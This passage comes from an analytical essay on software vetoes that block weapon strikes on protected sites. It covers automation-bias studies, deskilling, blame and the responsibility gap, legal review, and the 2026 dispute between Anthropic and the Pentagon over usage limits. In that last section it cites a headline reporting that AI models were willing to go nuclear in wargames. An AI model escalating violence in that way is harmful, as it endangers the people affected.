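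In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 participants identify targets in a simulation, with and without such a device. They varied how often the device's "unknown" response meant an enemy and told only half the participants the rate. They measured response bias, which is a person's readiness to call a target hostile, as distinct from their ability to tell friend from foe. Participants who were told the rate adjusted this readiness more appropriately than those who had to guess it.

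That result supports part of the worry about carelessness. The lack of a "friend" signal influences people's decisions to shoot, and they have trouble judging how much it should count. But the experiment doesn't show that they looked at the targets less carefully, which is what complacency would mean for a crew with a veto.

How much a crew can learn when the software doesn't veto a strike also depends on how good the software is at catching mistakes. In the example of 1,000 strikes, the software stops 80 percent of the mistaken ones and lets 935 strikes through. Four of those are mistaken, or about one in 234, compared with one in 50 without the software, so a crew could reasonably feel somewhat reassured. But if the software catches only 19 percent of the mistakes, about one in 58 of the strikes it lets through is still mistaken. The crew sees the same blank screen in both cases, but in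 the second it learns almost nothing from it.

Holbrook's experiments suggest that people would relax even when the machine gives them no good reason to. Participants' confidence rose by an average of 16 points out of 100 when the robot agreed with them, even though it agreed at random. An explicit "clear" message could therefore make a crew too confident. Silence may have a weaker effect than stated agreement, but the researchers did not compare the two.

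Better software could make complacency worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Checking a machine that is almost always right can seem like wasted effort. Organisations can also encourage people not to check. Horowitz and Kahn partly attribute the Patriot shootdowns in 2003 to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

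None of these studies measures how much more often a crew with a veto would order a mistaken strike. That increase matters most because the benefit in the earlier example disappears if the error rate rises fivefold. If the software catches none of the new mistakes, the benefit disappears before the error rate doubles. A little complacency would be tolerable with a veto that catches most errors, but could cancel the benefit of one that catches few.

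### Loss of skill

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, Güneysu (2026) warns of a slower effect, moral deskilling, in which people lose the ability to make ethical judgements because machines make them instead. The sociological idea of deskilling comes from Harry Braverman, who argued in 1974 that factory automation was devaluing skilled workers' knowledge. The philosopher Shannon Vallor later applied it to soldiers.

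Her argument rests on Aristotelian virtue ethics, which holds that people become just or restrained by repeatedly acting that way in situations where they have to notice what matters morally and decide what to do. If a machine handles those situations, soldiers get less practice. Güneysu adds that after a run of successes, soldiers would come to see the machine as an authority and think they no longer needed to question its output on moral grounds. New recruits would then learn from soldiers who had stopped checking.

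Nigel Biggar, a theologian, objects that soldiers who work with AI would become "differently skilled" rather than deskilled. Guha and Galliott consider Vallor's prediction of deskilling speculative, although Galliott, as co-designer of MinAI, had raised a similar worry about machines that make hard moral decisions for people. Güneysu replies that different skills can still be lesser ones, and that research has documented deskilling in civilian jobs such as nursing. He thinks it natural to expect the same in armed forces.

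This argument rests on an analogy, which is weaker still for a veto because Güneysu writes about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. With a veto, a human still makes every decision to attack and so keeps practising, unless complacency has turned the decision into a formality. A crew could even learn from a correct veto, because it reveals a mistake they might never have discovered. They could also learn the wrong lesson from false vetoes, particularly if these outnumber correct ones.

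Güneysu also sees early signs of moral deskilling in Gaza, where some Israeli soldiers mocked the dead and celebrated the demolition of buildings. He connects this to AI systems that suggest targets, including Lavender, which marks suspected fighters. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported that officers spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's suggestions before approving a bombing. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the Washington Post, think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably incorrect.

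Even if Abraham's account is right, it doesn't show that soldiers had lost a skill. Commanders had approved the use of Lavender's lists without requiring officers to check the underlying intelligence, so the officers may have been able to judge the targets but were not ordered to. The soldiers who mocked civilians were not necessarily the ones who used the software. Anger after the October 2023 attack and permissive rules of engagement are other possible causes, and Güneysu accepts that more research is needed to say how much AI contributed.

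Medicine offers firmer evidence that people can lose the skill of noticing things. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths in the bowel. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload might explain part of the drop.

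A pilot scanning the ground for signs of a hospital is doing something similar to a doctor looking for growths, so the result gives some support to the fear that crews would become worse at spotting protected objects. It is much weaker evidence that they would lose moral skill, such as the willingness to call off an attack that seems legal but wrong. That claim still seems to rest on little more than analogy.

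### Ways to keep people alert

Training is the most obvious remedy. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recommend it along with better design and procedures, based on case studies of Tesla's driver-assistance system, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and Army and Navy air defence. But case studies can't measure how well a remedy works. The comparison between cadets and the public is encouraging, but people were not randomly assigned to military training, so the training may not explain the difference. In the larger survey, people with a little background in AI were the most easily influenced, so a short briefing might leave soldiers in that group.

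Like Wang and colleagues, a Canadian defence project tested more directly how people respond when shown a machine's reliability. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises three experiments from the project, which studied devices for telling friend from foe. People did not always trust the devices to the right degree, but their trust guided how they used them. In the third experiment, people were better at telling friend from foe when the display showed reliability through a graphic that visibly degraded. They also relied on the device more appropriately when this information was part of the main display than when it appeared separately.

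A general assurance has less effect. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, describing the AI as extensively tested raised the chance that people changed their answer by less than two percentage points. The effect was larger among the cadets, who changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as well tested.

Explaining why an automated aid makes mistakes can also lead people to trust it too much. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, asked students to find a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain with help from an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, the students distrusted even reliable versions of it. Telling them why it might make mistakes restored their trust, even when that trust was unwarranted. A display for a veto should therefore show how often the software fails, as well as why, and update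 the failure rate when conditions change.

Another proposal is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. A veto already works this way, because it acts on an order that someone has given. But deciding first is not enough to protect against deference. Holbrook's participants also answered first, and they still gave way more than half the time.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest stronger measures to make people think longer, such as requiring them to deliberate before the advice appears, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced overtrust in AI, but the participants were planning healthy meals, and nobody has shown that the measures work for decisions to kill. A crew that felt sure of its target would also never see a veto that appears only on request, because it would not ask for one.

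A designer could instead keep the veto silent until the moment of release. The crew would then have to judge the target without seeing a "clear" message during planning or aiming. This might reduce carelessness, but the crew would still know that the software was there. Hiding the software from them completely would repeat one of the mistakes Boeing made with MCAS. Nobody seems to have tested this proposal on weapons. Auto GCAS also acts at the last moment, but its pilots have a strong reason to keep watching the ground because their own lives are at stake.

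### What an experiment on a veto would need

Participants in these tests should be serving soldiers or aircrew, but even tests that use soldiers can be very small. Kogler's *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003) used twelve soldiers to study infantry decisions about friendly and enemy targets.

To measure carelessness, the experimenters would have to record each order before the software could block it. They could assign crews at random to three groups. The first would know it had no software veto, the second would have a working one, and the third would believe it had one although the software was switched off. This deception would endanger nobody if the weapons were simulated. If the third group ordered more attacks on protected targets than the first, the difference would come from expecting the software to catch mistakes, since it blocked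 no orders in either group.

Most targets in the experiment would have to be lawful, as they probably are in war. If half of them were hospitals, crews would often see correct vetoes and learn to trust the software more than they should. But detecting a change in how often crews make rare mistakes requires a large experiment. Suppose crews without a veto order mistaken attacks 2 percent of the time, and the experimenters want to detect a rise to 3.6 percent, at which a veto that catches none of the additional mistakes would no longer have any benefit. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that rise at the 5 percent significance level, they would need about 1,660 orders in each group. In practice they would need more, because orders from the same crew are not independent.

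To measure deference, they would include false vetoes that crews could recognise, for example because a radio message had warned that a red cross was fake. They would then count how often crews accepted false vetoes and overrode correct ones. Only some crews should be able to see what triggered the veto, since that may explain much of the difference between the cadets and Holbrook's participants.

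Loss of skill would take longer to appear. The experimenters could test crews without the software before they start using it and again after several months of use, and compare them with crews that had trained without it. The tests would need to cover both spotting protected objects and deciding what to do in doubtful cases, because a crew could lose one skill and keep the other.

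## Whether responsibility moves to the machine

People in the deference experiments often gave up their own answer for a machine's, and critics of the veto expect people to give up responsibility too. One of the main arguments against autonomous weapons listed in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an overview of the field, is that they take responsibility away from humans. Whether a veto would do the same depends on whether responsibility means causing a death, being to blame for it, being legally liable for it, or feeling guilty about it.

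### Cause, blame, liability and guilt

A machine can cause a death. Miller (2025), a philosopher who writes about autonomous weapons, counts AI-enabled robots as causal agents, along with volcanoes and human beings.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, says that people are blameworthy only if they acted without coercion, had the autonomy, knowledge and capability to make the decision, and could reasonably foresee its consequences. Miller thinks no AI system can be morally responsible, because AI systems cannot recognise or respond to moral reasons.

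Legal liability depends on which law applies. A criminal court asks what the accused knew and intended. A military can discipline someone for carelessness that was not a crime, and a state can owe compensation even when no individual is guilty.

Guilt can differ from all of these. A pilot may feel guilty about a death that nobody could have prevented, or feel nothing after carelessly causing one.

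The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 shows that the questions of who caused deaths, who is punished for them and who pays compensation can have very different answers. The crew of the USS Vincennes caused 290 deaths, but the US Navy court-martialled nobody. In 1996 the US government agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

A machine veto adds another possible cause of the outcome. It changes who is to blame or liable only if it changes what a person knew, could foresee or could do.

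### The check stays silent and civilians die

Suppose a crew mistakes a clinic for a command post. The veto software fails to detect the faded red cross on the roof, and the bomb kills patients. The crew's attack caused the deaths, which would also have happened without the software. The missed veto is a cause only in the way a lifeguard's inattention can be a cause of drowning, because people were relying on the software to prevent the harm.

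The operator is responsible for how carefully they identified the target, and their duty to verify it does not shrink because a machine is also checking. But the absence of a veto is evidence that the identification is correct, and a crew can fairly give it the weight they were trained to give it. If instructors said that the software catches 80 percent of mistakes when the true figure is 19 percent, whoever supplied the wrong number bears much of the blame for the crew's confidence.

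The commander is responsible for the conditions in which the crew relies on the check. A commander can foresee the mistakes that will follow from sending crews out at night with software that needs to see colours, or from stopping staff from consulting the no-strike list because the software now does it.

Whether the designers are to blame is less obvious. If engineers promised a check that catches four mistakes in five, and tested it honestly, they haven't broken their promise when one gets through. They are to blame if they hid a weakness or tested the software only on easy images, but a missed veto doesn't prove they did either.

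The state is responsible for the strike as a whole. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do, and if it breaks the rules it must pay compensation where the case demands it. But an honest mistake made after every feasible precaution may not break the rules. The patients' families could then have no legal claim, and the same might have been true if the bomb had carried no software.

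### The check blocks a lawful shot and soldiers die

Suppose instead that an enemy crew is firing a mortar at a platoon from the back of a truck. The software mistakes red paint on the truck for an emblem and blocks the strike. Two soldiers die before anyone can override it.

The enemy crew killed them, which the law of war allows because combatants may attack each other. The law also never obliges an army to attack a lawful target, so the false veto breaks no rule of war, although somebody may still be at fault.

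If the operator had no time to override the veto, they could not have prevented the deaths and so don't meet Devitt's condition of capability. They share the blame if they had time and could see that the red mark was only paint. If the software could block the only weapon available, the commander is responsible for giving the platoon no other support. The designer is responsible for false vetoes if they were more frequent than the force had reason to expect.

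The state has the most to explain, because it approved a machine veto that would sometimes leave its own soldiers undefended in order to spare civilians. That can be a reasonable choice, but the government should defend it openly and not describe each resulting death as a malfunction.

The law on compensation for families varies greatly between countries. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court allowed relatives of British soldiers killed in Iraq to continue their claims against the Ministry of Defence, including one over its failure to equip tanks with technology for identifying friendly vehicles. American courts do not let service members sue the government for injuries that arise from their service.

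American law also protects suppliers. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The US Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not. This rule suits a hatch better than an image-recognition network, because nobody can precisely specify everything that a network should accept as a red cross. The specification might instead set a maximum rate of false vetoes under agreed test conditions.

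### A human overrides the check and is wrong

In the last case, the software correctly recognises a hospital. The crew insists that the red cross is fake, overrides the veto and kills patients. The machine worked as its designers intended, and people caused the deaths.

In the worked example with 1,000 strikes, a veto raised the chance that the target was protected from 2 percent to about 25 percent. The crew might point out that about three in four vetoes were therefore false, but without further evidence, nobody should attack a building that has a one-in-four chance of being a hospital. A reliable report that the enemy painted the cross last night might be enough, but irritation at earlier false vetoes is not.

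The commander answers for letting crews get into the habit of overriding and, if the procedure requires a second person to approve the override, for approving it. The designer may share the blame if the screen didn't show what had triggered the veto. The state answers as it would for any other strike, but it would find it harder to claim that nobody could have known.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that the makers and users of a machine that learns from experience cannot fully predict or control its behaviour, so it would be unfair to blame them for what it does, and that blaming the machine makes no sense either.

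The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. As Schieman explains in *The Soldier's Share*, Sparrow argues that if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, it would be unjust to hold the engineers, the commander or the machine accountable. He believes a just war requires somebody to be responsible for every wrongful killing, so he concludes that using such weapons would always be wrong.

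Sparrow's argument does not cover the strike in which the software failed to recognize the clinic. As Schieman points out, Sparrow accepts that many existing weapons guide themselves, and thinks they raise no new ethical questions if a human operator selects their targets. A bomb with a veto is a weapon of this kind. The software's failure to veto the strike doesn't change the fact that a person chose the clinic as the target.

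A responsibility gap is more likely to appear after a false veto. Nobody decided to spare the truck with the mortar. The engineers may be unable to explain why their network classified a patch of red paint as an emblem, the commander had no reason to expect the error, and the operator had no time to intervene. This gap would be narrower than Sparrow's, because the machine has not unlawfully killed anyone. But the soldiers' families could still find that nobody accepts blame for the veto.

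Miller doubts that even weapons that choose targets create a gap in moral responsibility. He argues that politicians and commanders are responsible if they deploy a weapon that they know, or should know, is unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share the responsibility. On this view, people can be to blame for taking a risk even if they didn't foresee the particular accident. That is convincing for a veto, because testers can estimate how often it will block lawful strikes. A force that accepts a false-veto rate of 5 percent can foresee that false vetoes will happen, even if it can't predict which strikes they will block.

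When people share responsibility, each may feel that the others hold most of it. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan have described this in ordinary airstrikes. The analyst thinks the commander demanded an unrealistic casualty estimate, the commander thinks the estimate was sound, and both blame the deaths on poor intelligence. A machine veto gives everyone involved one more thing to blame.

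But one person can be to blame without reducing anyone else's blame. Schieman uses the case of Steven Green, a US soldier who raped and murdered a 14-year-old girl in Iraq and killed her family. Green had told a military mental-health team several times that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and his superiors kept him on duty. Schieman argues that their failure makes them blameworthy without making Green any less so. Similarly, an engineer's careless testing can be a serious wrong without lessening the pilot's blame for looking carelessly at the target.

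### Whose will the veto carries out

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) defends weapons that operate without supervision, as long as people set firm limits on them beforehand. He distinguishes systems that extend a user's will from systems to which the user offloads it.

One of Wood's examples is an office thermostat. He sets it to 72°F, and it adjusts the heating and cooling without asking him. A more advanced version measures how warm he feels, so it lowers the temperature when he wears a thick sweater. The cold room could then make a visiting colleague ill if they have a medical condition that requires them to stay warm. Wood argues that he controlled the thermostat all along, even if he could change the setting only in the early morning, and that he failed in his duty by forgetting about his colleague.

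This argument is easier to accept for a narrow veto than for the weapons Wood has in mind, because "do not hit anything marked with a red cross" is a much simpler setting than a description of whom to kill. But the argument leaves open whose will the veto extends. When the veto blocks a strike, it works against what the pilot wants at that moment and carries out what somebody else decided earlier. Whoever chose the prohibitions and the level of certainty, who may be a supplier the pilot has never met, is therefore responsible for the false vetoes that those choices made likely.

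A check that computes proportionality comes closer to offloading responsibility. A commander who relies on Arkin's table to determine how many civilian deaths are acceptable avoids a judgement that the law expects a person to make.

### Moral buffers and moral cover

People may feel less responsible even if they are no less to blame. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, called this effect a moral buffer in 2004. She was concerned about the screens people use to control weapons from far away. A computer between a person and the target can make killing feel remote and let the person feel that the computer made the decision.

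Her argument doesn't depend on the machine choosing targets, so it also applies to a veto. A crew that has seen the software stop bad strikes may start to treat the absence of a veto as permission, reassured that the software would have stopped them if the strike were wrong.

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), Filler says he thinks the main danger of military AI is that military leaders will hide behind it. Confidence scores and layers of procedural validation can work as a "moral car wash", so that a leader experiences violence as technically authorised rather than as a personal decision. Filler believes that any gap in accountability comes from the choices of institutions rather than from the technology itself.

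Filler mostly discusses systems that recommend or carry out attacks, but his warning applies at least as well to a veto. A strike passes a check for protected objects when the software finds none of a few listed symbols and gestures. The check does not cover whether the intelligence was good or whether the target was worth the risk. A commander might question a faulty recommendation, but a strike that has passed the check may seem to have moral approval, because the check looks like an ethical safeguard.

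*The Case for Ethical AI in the Military* (Galliott and Scholz, 2020) lists "complacency and responsibility transfer" among the potential consequences of MinAI. Under its guidelines, commanders, developers and defence departments are accountable for MinAI weapons, and people should be aware of transfers of responsibility and record them. A record could show who was in charge at a given moment, but not whether that person was paying attention.

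MinAI's design supports a stronger reply. The software ignores a clinic that the planners listed as expected, so they cannot claim that it approved the risk to that clinic. They could still use the software as an excuse for not looking for clinics.

Filler also warns against refusing to use AI to avoid moral blame. Suppose a more precise but less proven AI system is available under strict limits, but a commander keeps to a slower or less discriminating human process because it is more predictable. In Filler's view, that commander accepts avoidable harm for the sake of moral safety. By this reasoning, leaving a veto switched off could also be blameworthy if there was good reason to expect the veto to prevent more harm than it caused.

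### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, and so protects the system and its makers. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. She found the pattern in aviation, where investigators and the public kept focusing on the pilot as automation took over more of the flying.

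The legal scholar Marta Bo draws on Elish's work in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, a reply to an article about autonomous weapons. She adds that some cases about automated cars have also placed most of the responsibility on the person at the wheel. She fears that courts will do the same to the operators of AI targeting systems.

Cummings expects operators to feel less responsible, while Elish expects others to blame them too much. These claims are compatible, because a pilot could feel less responsible because of the software and still take all the blame when it fails.

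Elish's cases involve people who had little control over the automation. A pilot who ordered a strike had a lot of control, so blaming that pilot for a mistaken target is often fair. It becomes unfair if the force exaggerated what the software could do, or gave the pilot three seconds to judge a veto and later treated the override as a free choice. Bo cites the "forced error", a person's mistake that earlier failures in the system had made inevitable.

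Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, make a similar criticism of AI used for targeting in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. They argue that human oversight exists in name, but that incentives, automation bias and opaque systems undermine it. If the right to override a veto is equally nominal, it may mainly provide someone to blame.

### Whom people blame when a car fails to intervene

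Nobody appears to have measured whom people blame after a machine veto on a weapon fails. The closest experiments concern cars that a human and a machine control together. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian, and asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. The "machine driver" was either the car or the company that made it.

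One of the cars closely resembles a weapon with a veto. A human drives, and a machine takes over if the human makes a mistake. The researchers described two kinds of failure. In a missed intervention, the human is about to hit a pedestrian and the machine fails to overrule the driver. In a bad intervention, the human is driving safely and the machine swerves into a pedestrian.

When a machine failed to correct a human's mistake, participants blamed the machine less than the human. They also blamed it less than machines that behaved the same way with no human to share the blame. In one experiment, the machine's blame score was 48.5 when it failed to overrule a human and 75.6 when it made the same fatal mistake driving alone. In another, a machine that failed to correct a human scored 53.4, compared with 68 for machines in a car where one machine failed to correct another.

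The pattern was similar when the machine drove and the human was supposed to intervene. In the first of those experiments, people rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine across both arrangements, which suggests they were not simply blaming whoever had been steering.

The difference was much smaller in the most representative test, in which 2,000 Americans read realistic newspaper articles about such crashes. The human scored only 2.6 points more than the machine overall, and scored higher in 33 of 40 demographic groups. A gap that small would hardly protect a manufacturer from criticism.

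The result was very different for bad interventions, where the driver who made the mistake scored about 60 points higher than the one who had been driving correctly. Whether the driver at fault was human or machine made no reliable difference. People were willing to blame a machine when it alone was at fault.

If people judge weapons in the same way, they would blame the crew more than the software when both failed to recognise a clinic. They would blame the software heavily if it diverted a bomb into a field and killed a farmer. Their response to the platoon under mortar fire is harder to predict, because the car in the experiment killed the pedestrian directly, whereas the false veto left an enemy free to kill. People often judge allowing a death less harshly than causing one.

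Awad and colleagues suspect that their findings extend to soldiers and other people who work with machines, but warn that each field will have its own complications. A court martial would hear evidence about training, orders and the reliability of the software. The participants read short stories about strangers, so the experiments did not measure how responsible a driver or pilot would feel.

Blame could influence how vetoes are designed. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) suggests that manufacturers might make their guardian systems more passive, because they are blamed less for a crash the system failed to prevent than for one it caused. A weapons supplier would have a similar motive to set a veto so that it rarely acts. More strikes on hospitals would then go ahead, but the crew would take most of the blame for them.

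Users also have an incentive to let the machine take the blame. Awad and colleagues worry that drivers might learn not to correct a machine's mistaken intervention for this reason. A soldier who knowingly lets a false veto stand would be doing the same thing. Awad and colleagues also mention suspicions that judges rely too much on risk-assessment tables when deciding whom to release before trial, because the table takes some of the blame if a released person commits a crime.

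### Machines' mistakes and people's mistakes

Bo's essay is part of an exchange in the *Harvard National Security Journal* with Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law. In 2023 Heller argued that critics of autonomous weapons hold them to a standard that human soldiers don't meet. A soldier commits no war crime by attacking a vehicle they honestly believe is an enemy tank, even if the people inside are civilians, or by firing a normally reliable missile that malfunctions. Heller therefore thinks a gap in accountability matters only if autonomous weapons widen the gap that already exists, and he expects them to make fewer mistakes than people.

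Bo accepts that the existing gap is real, but objects to treating it as inevitable. Calling every wrong strike a "mistake" can hide failures that an organisation keeps repeating. She also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison, because militaries keep much of the relevant information secret and there are no good statistics on how often human soldiers choose the wrong target. People and machines also increasingly make these decisions together, which means that many errors come from both.

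The veto supports parts of both arguments. Every mistaken strike that follows a missed veto involves both a human error and a machine error, so counting them separately would be misleading, as Bo says. But Heller's question about whether the gap grows is a good one to ask about a veto. It can be answered by comparing the same crews with and without the software, without deciding whether machines are better than people.

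If the software checks a target and doesn't veto the strike, the gap in legal responsibility probably stays about the same size. A crew that honestly mistook a clinic for a command post would usually have escaped criminal liability without the software too, though the lack of a veto might make their honest belief easier to prove. The gap should narrow if the crew overrides a veto, because they can no longer claim that nothing had suggested the building was a clinic.

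Bo expects the law to change. War crimes that concern how forces conduct attacks usually require intent, a requirement that fits a person who sets out to kill civilians but not one who supervises a machine badly. She predicts that courts will pay more attention to failures to act and whether the accused could foresee and understand the risk. A veto would make such cases easier to judge if the force had measured the veto's failure rates and told its crews about them.

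### Whether a silent check excuses a commander

Command responsibility has a broad meaning within armed forces and a narrower one in criminal law. Filler explains the broad meaning with US Navy Regulations, which make a captain responsible for the ship at all times. If a negligent collision happens while the captain is asleep, the Navy can remove her from command because she failed to build a crew that could act responsibly without her. Under this standard, a machine's failure to veto a bad decision to fire does not excuse the commander, who chose to rely on the machine and had to know its limits.

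In international criminal law, commanders can be guilty of crimes their subordinates commit if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. A crew that makes an honest mistake usually hasn't committed a crime either, so the commander had no crime to prevent or punish. A commander who personally ordered the strike could still be liable for that order.

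The US military disciplined 16 people, including a general, for errors that contributed to the attack on the hospital in Kunduz. But it charged nobody with a crime, because investigators concluded that the people involved had not known they were attacking a hospital.

A check that raised no objection would probably have helped the commanders in such a case, since it would be further evidence that they believed the target was lawful. It would help much less if they knew the software's no-strike list was outdated, because relying on a safeguard one knows to be broken is not a precaution. A commander with other reasons for doubt would still have to investigate them, whatever the software showed.

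When a weapon can abort in flight, the commander makes the real decision long before the strike. Devitt suggests that commanders could sign an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Before signing, the commander would watch the system in simulations, slowed down enough for a person to follow. A directive for a veto could specify which objects stop an attack, where a diverted bomb may fall and how many false vetoes are acceptable. Commanders who had signed it could hardly claim later that they did not expect the behaviour it described.

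### Whether an overridden check convicts

Suppose software at the headquarters had matched the gunship's target to the hospital in Kunduz, and an officer had overridden the warning. Nobody could then have said that the people in charge didn't know the target was a hospital. The officer would have faced a much more serious accusation, but the override alone would not have proved a war crime.

Someone who sincerely believes that the software is wrong does not intend to attack a hospital. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, the prosecution would normally have to prove intent, but other courts have accepted less. In convicting the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić in 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Under that standard, an officer who overrode a warning without reading it would run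 a serious risk of conviction. An officer who had checked recent images, phoned the hospital's operator and recorded good reasons for doubting the match would have a strong defence, even if those reasons proved mistaken.

The record of overrides may therefore matter more than any single override. Filler separates traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system produced its output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the result. A log provides only traceability. But he thinks AI can record the information behind a decision more objectively than people remember it, and that such records can sharpen accountability.

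They could also do so higher up the chain of command. Suppose that a unit overrides 30 vetoes in a month, and reviewers find that eight of the vetoes were correct. A commander who receives that report and changes nothing has been warned that the unit could wrongly fire on a hospital. If the evidence shows that crews were firing recklessly, the report could help prove that the commander should have known. That gives commanders a reason to stop the habit of overriding vetoes, but also a reason not to ask for the report. The force would therefore need to send the logs automatically to someone outside the unit with the power to open an investigation.

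## Who writes the rules the veto enforces

The rules a veto enforces include which symbols stop an attack and whether a pilot can override the veto. These rules could come from the government whose forces use the weapon, the company that supplies the software, or a group of states that agree on a common standard.

### Legal review of a weapon with a veto

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Each state carries out its own review and doesn't have to publish the result. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but its armed forces have reviewed new weapons under their own rules since the 1970s.

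A guided bomb that has already passed a legal review would need another if engineers gave it a veto. The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews covers existing weapons whose function changes, and a veto changes where the bomb can land. The first reviewers assessed a bomb that flies to the point the pilot chose. With a veto, the bomb can divert because of something its camera detects, so the new reviewers would have to examine how it selects another place to land and whether it can disarm itself on the way.

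Engineers may retrain an image-recognition network every few weeks, and a new version could recognise more ambulances but fewer field hospitals. It is unclear how big a change has to be before lawyers must review the system again. A force could repeat the tests after each update and reopen the legal review only if the rate of false or missed vetoes exceeded a limit the reviewers had accepted.

Article 36 doesn't require a state to consider whether it could make a lawful weapon safer. An ordinary guided bomb that can't recognise a hospital passes review because a crew can use it lawfully. Galliott and Scholz propose making their check a recommended standard. Governments could ignore the recommendation, but reviewers could compare new weapons against it, and a government that left the check out might have to explain why.

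### Whether a force must use a veto it owns

The duty to take feasible precautions may go further than Article 36. When they joined the Protocol, several states declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A commander who switches off a working veto therefore has to argue that using it was not practicable.

That argument would be hard to make for a planned strike, where a false match with the no-strike list may require no more than a phone call. It would be much easier to make when troops are under fire, or when tests have shown that the software catches few mistakes.

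Lawyers have had a similar debate about guided bombs. A common view is that no general rule requires a force to use them in every attack, but a force that has them may have to use them in a crowded city. Armies can defend their use of unguided bombs by arguing that guided ones are expensive and scarce. This argument is weaker for a veto, because copying the software onto another bomb costs almost nothing if the bomb already has a suitable camera and can steer.

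The duty could also discourage governments from acquiring a veto. Article 57 covers the precautions a force is able to take, and lawyers don't usually read it as a duty to buy better equipment. A government could therefore avoid having to justify leaving a veto switched off by not buying one. A recommended standard would reduce this advantage, since the government would have to defend that decision.

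### US policy on human judgement

In early 2026 the main US rule on autonomy in weapons was still the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. As Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains, it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

The directive requires a weapon to stop or consult the operator if it cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. This rule is close to an abort, but it holds the weapon to the commander's intent, whereas a machine veto blocks an attack the commander wanted.

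A hard stop might even conflict with the directive. Its drafters were concerned about machines that fire without enough human judgement, but an officer could argue that a bomb that blocks the pilot's decision to fire also leaves too little room for human judgement. A veto with an override would be easier to defend.

The political leadership has shown little interest in new restraints. In *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Hiebert quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promising "maximum lethality, not tepid legality" in September 2025. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy is mainly about getting AI into use quickly. Fudan University's summary describes department-wide access to the most advanced models, and software agents for campaign planning, battle management and decision support. In his memo on the strategy, Hegseth also told officials to put "any lawful use"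 language into AI contracts. That language would allow a veto the Pentagon ordered, but not one a supplier added on its own initiative.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, fought the Pentagon for most of 2026 over who writes such rules. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account in a court petition. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government, and six months later insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

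In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give up those two limits. He said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request but would strongly prefer to keep serving the military with both limits in place, according to Q Radio's *AI willing to go nuclear in wargames, study finds*. Amodei said current models were not reliable enough to power autonomous weapons, but he accepted that such weapons might become critical to national defence and offered to help with research on making them more reliable.

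The Pentagon argued that it must be free to use technology it has acquired for any lawful purpose, and that private suppliers should not dictate how, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. This argument is about authority and doesn't depend on whether Claude is reliable enough for such a weapon or whether the Pentagon planned to build one.

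On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, a term the government had previously kept for foreign adversaries. The Pentagon made the label formal in March under two laws. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

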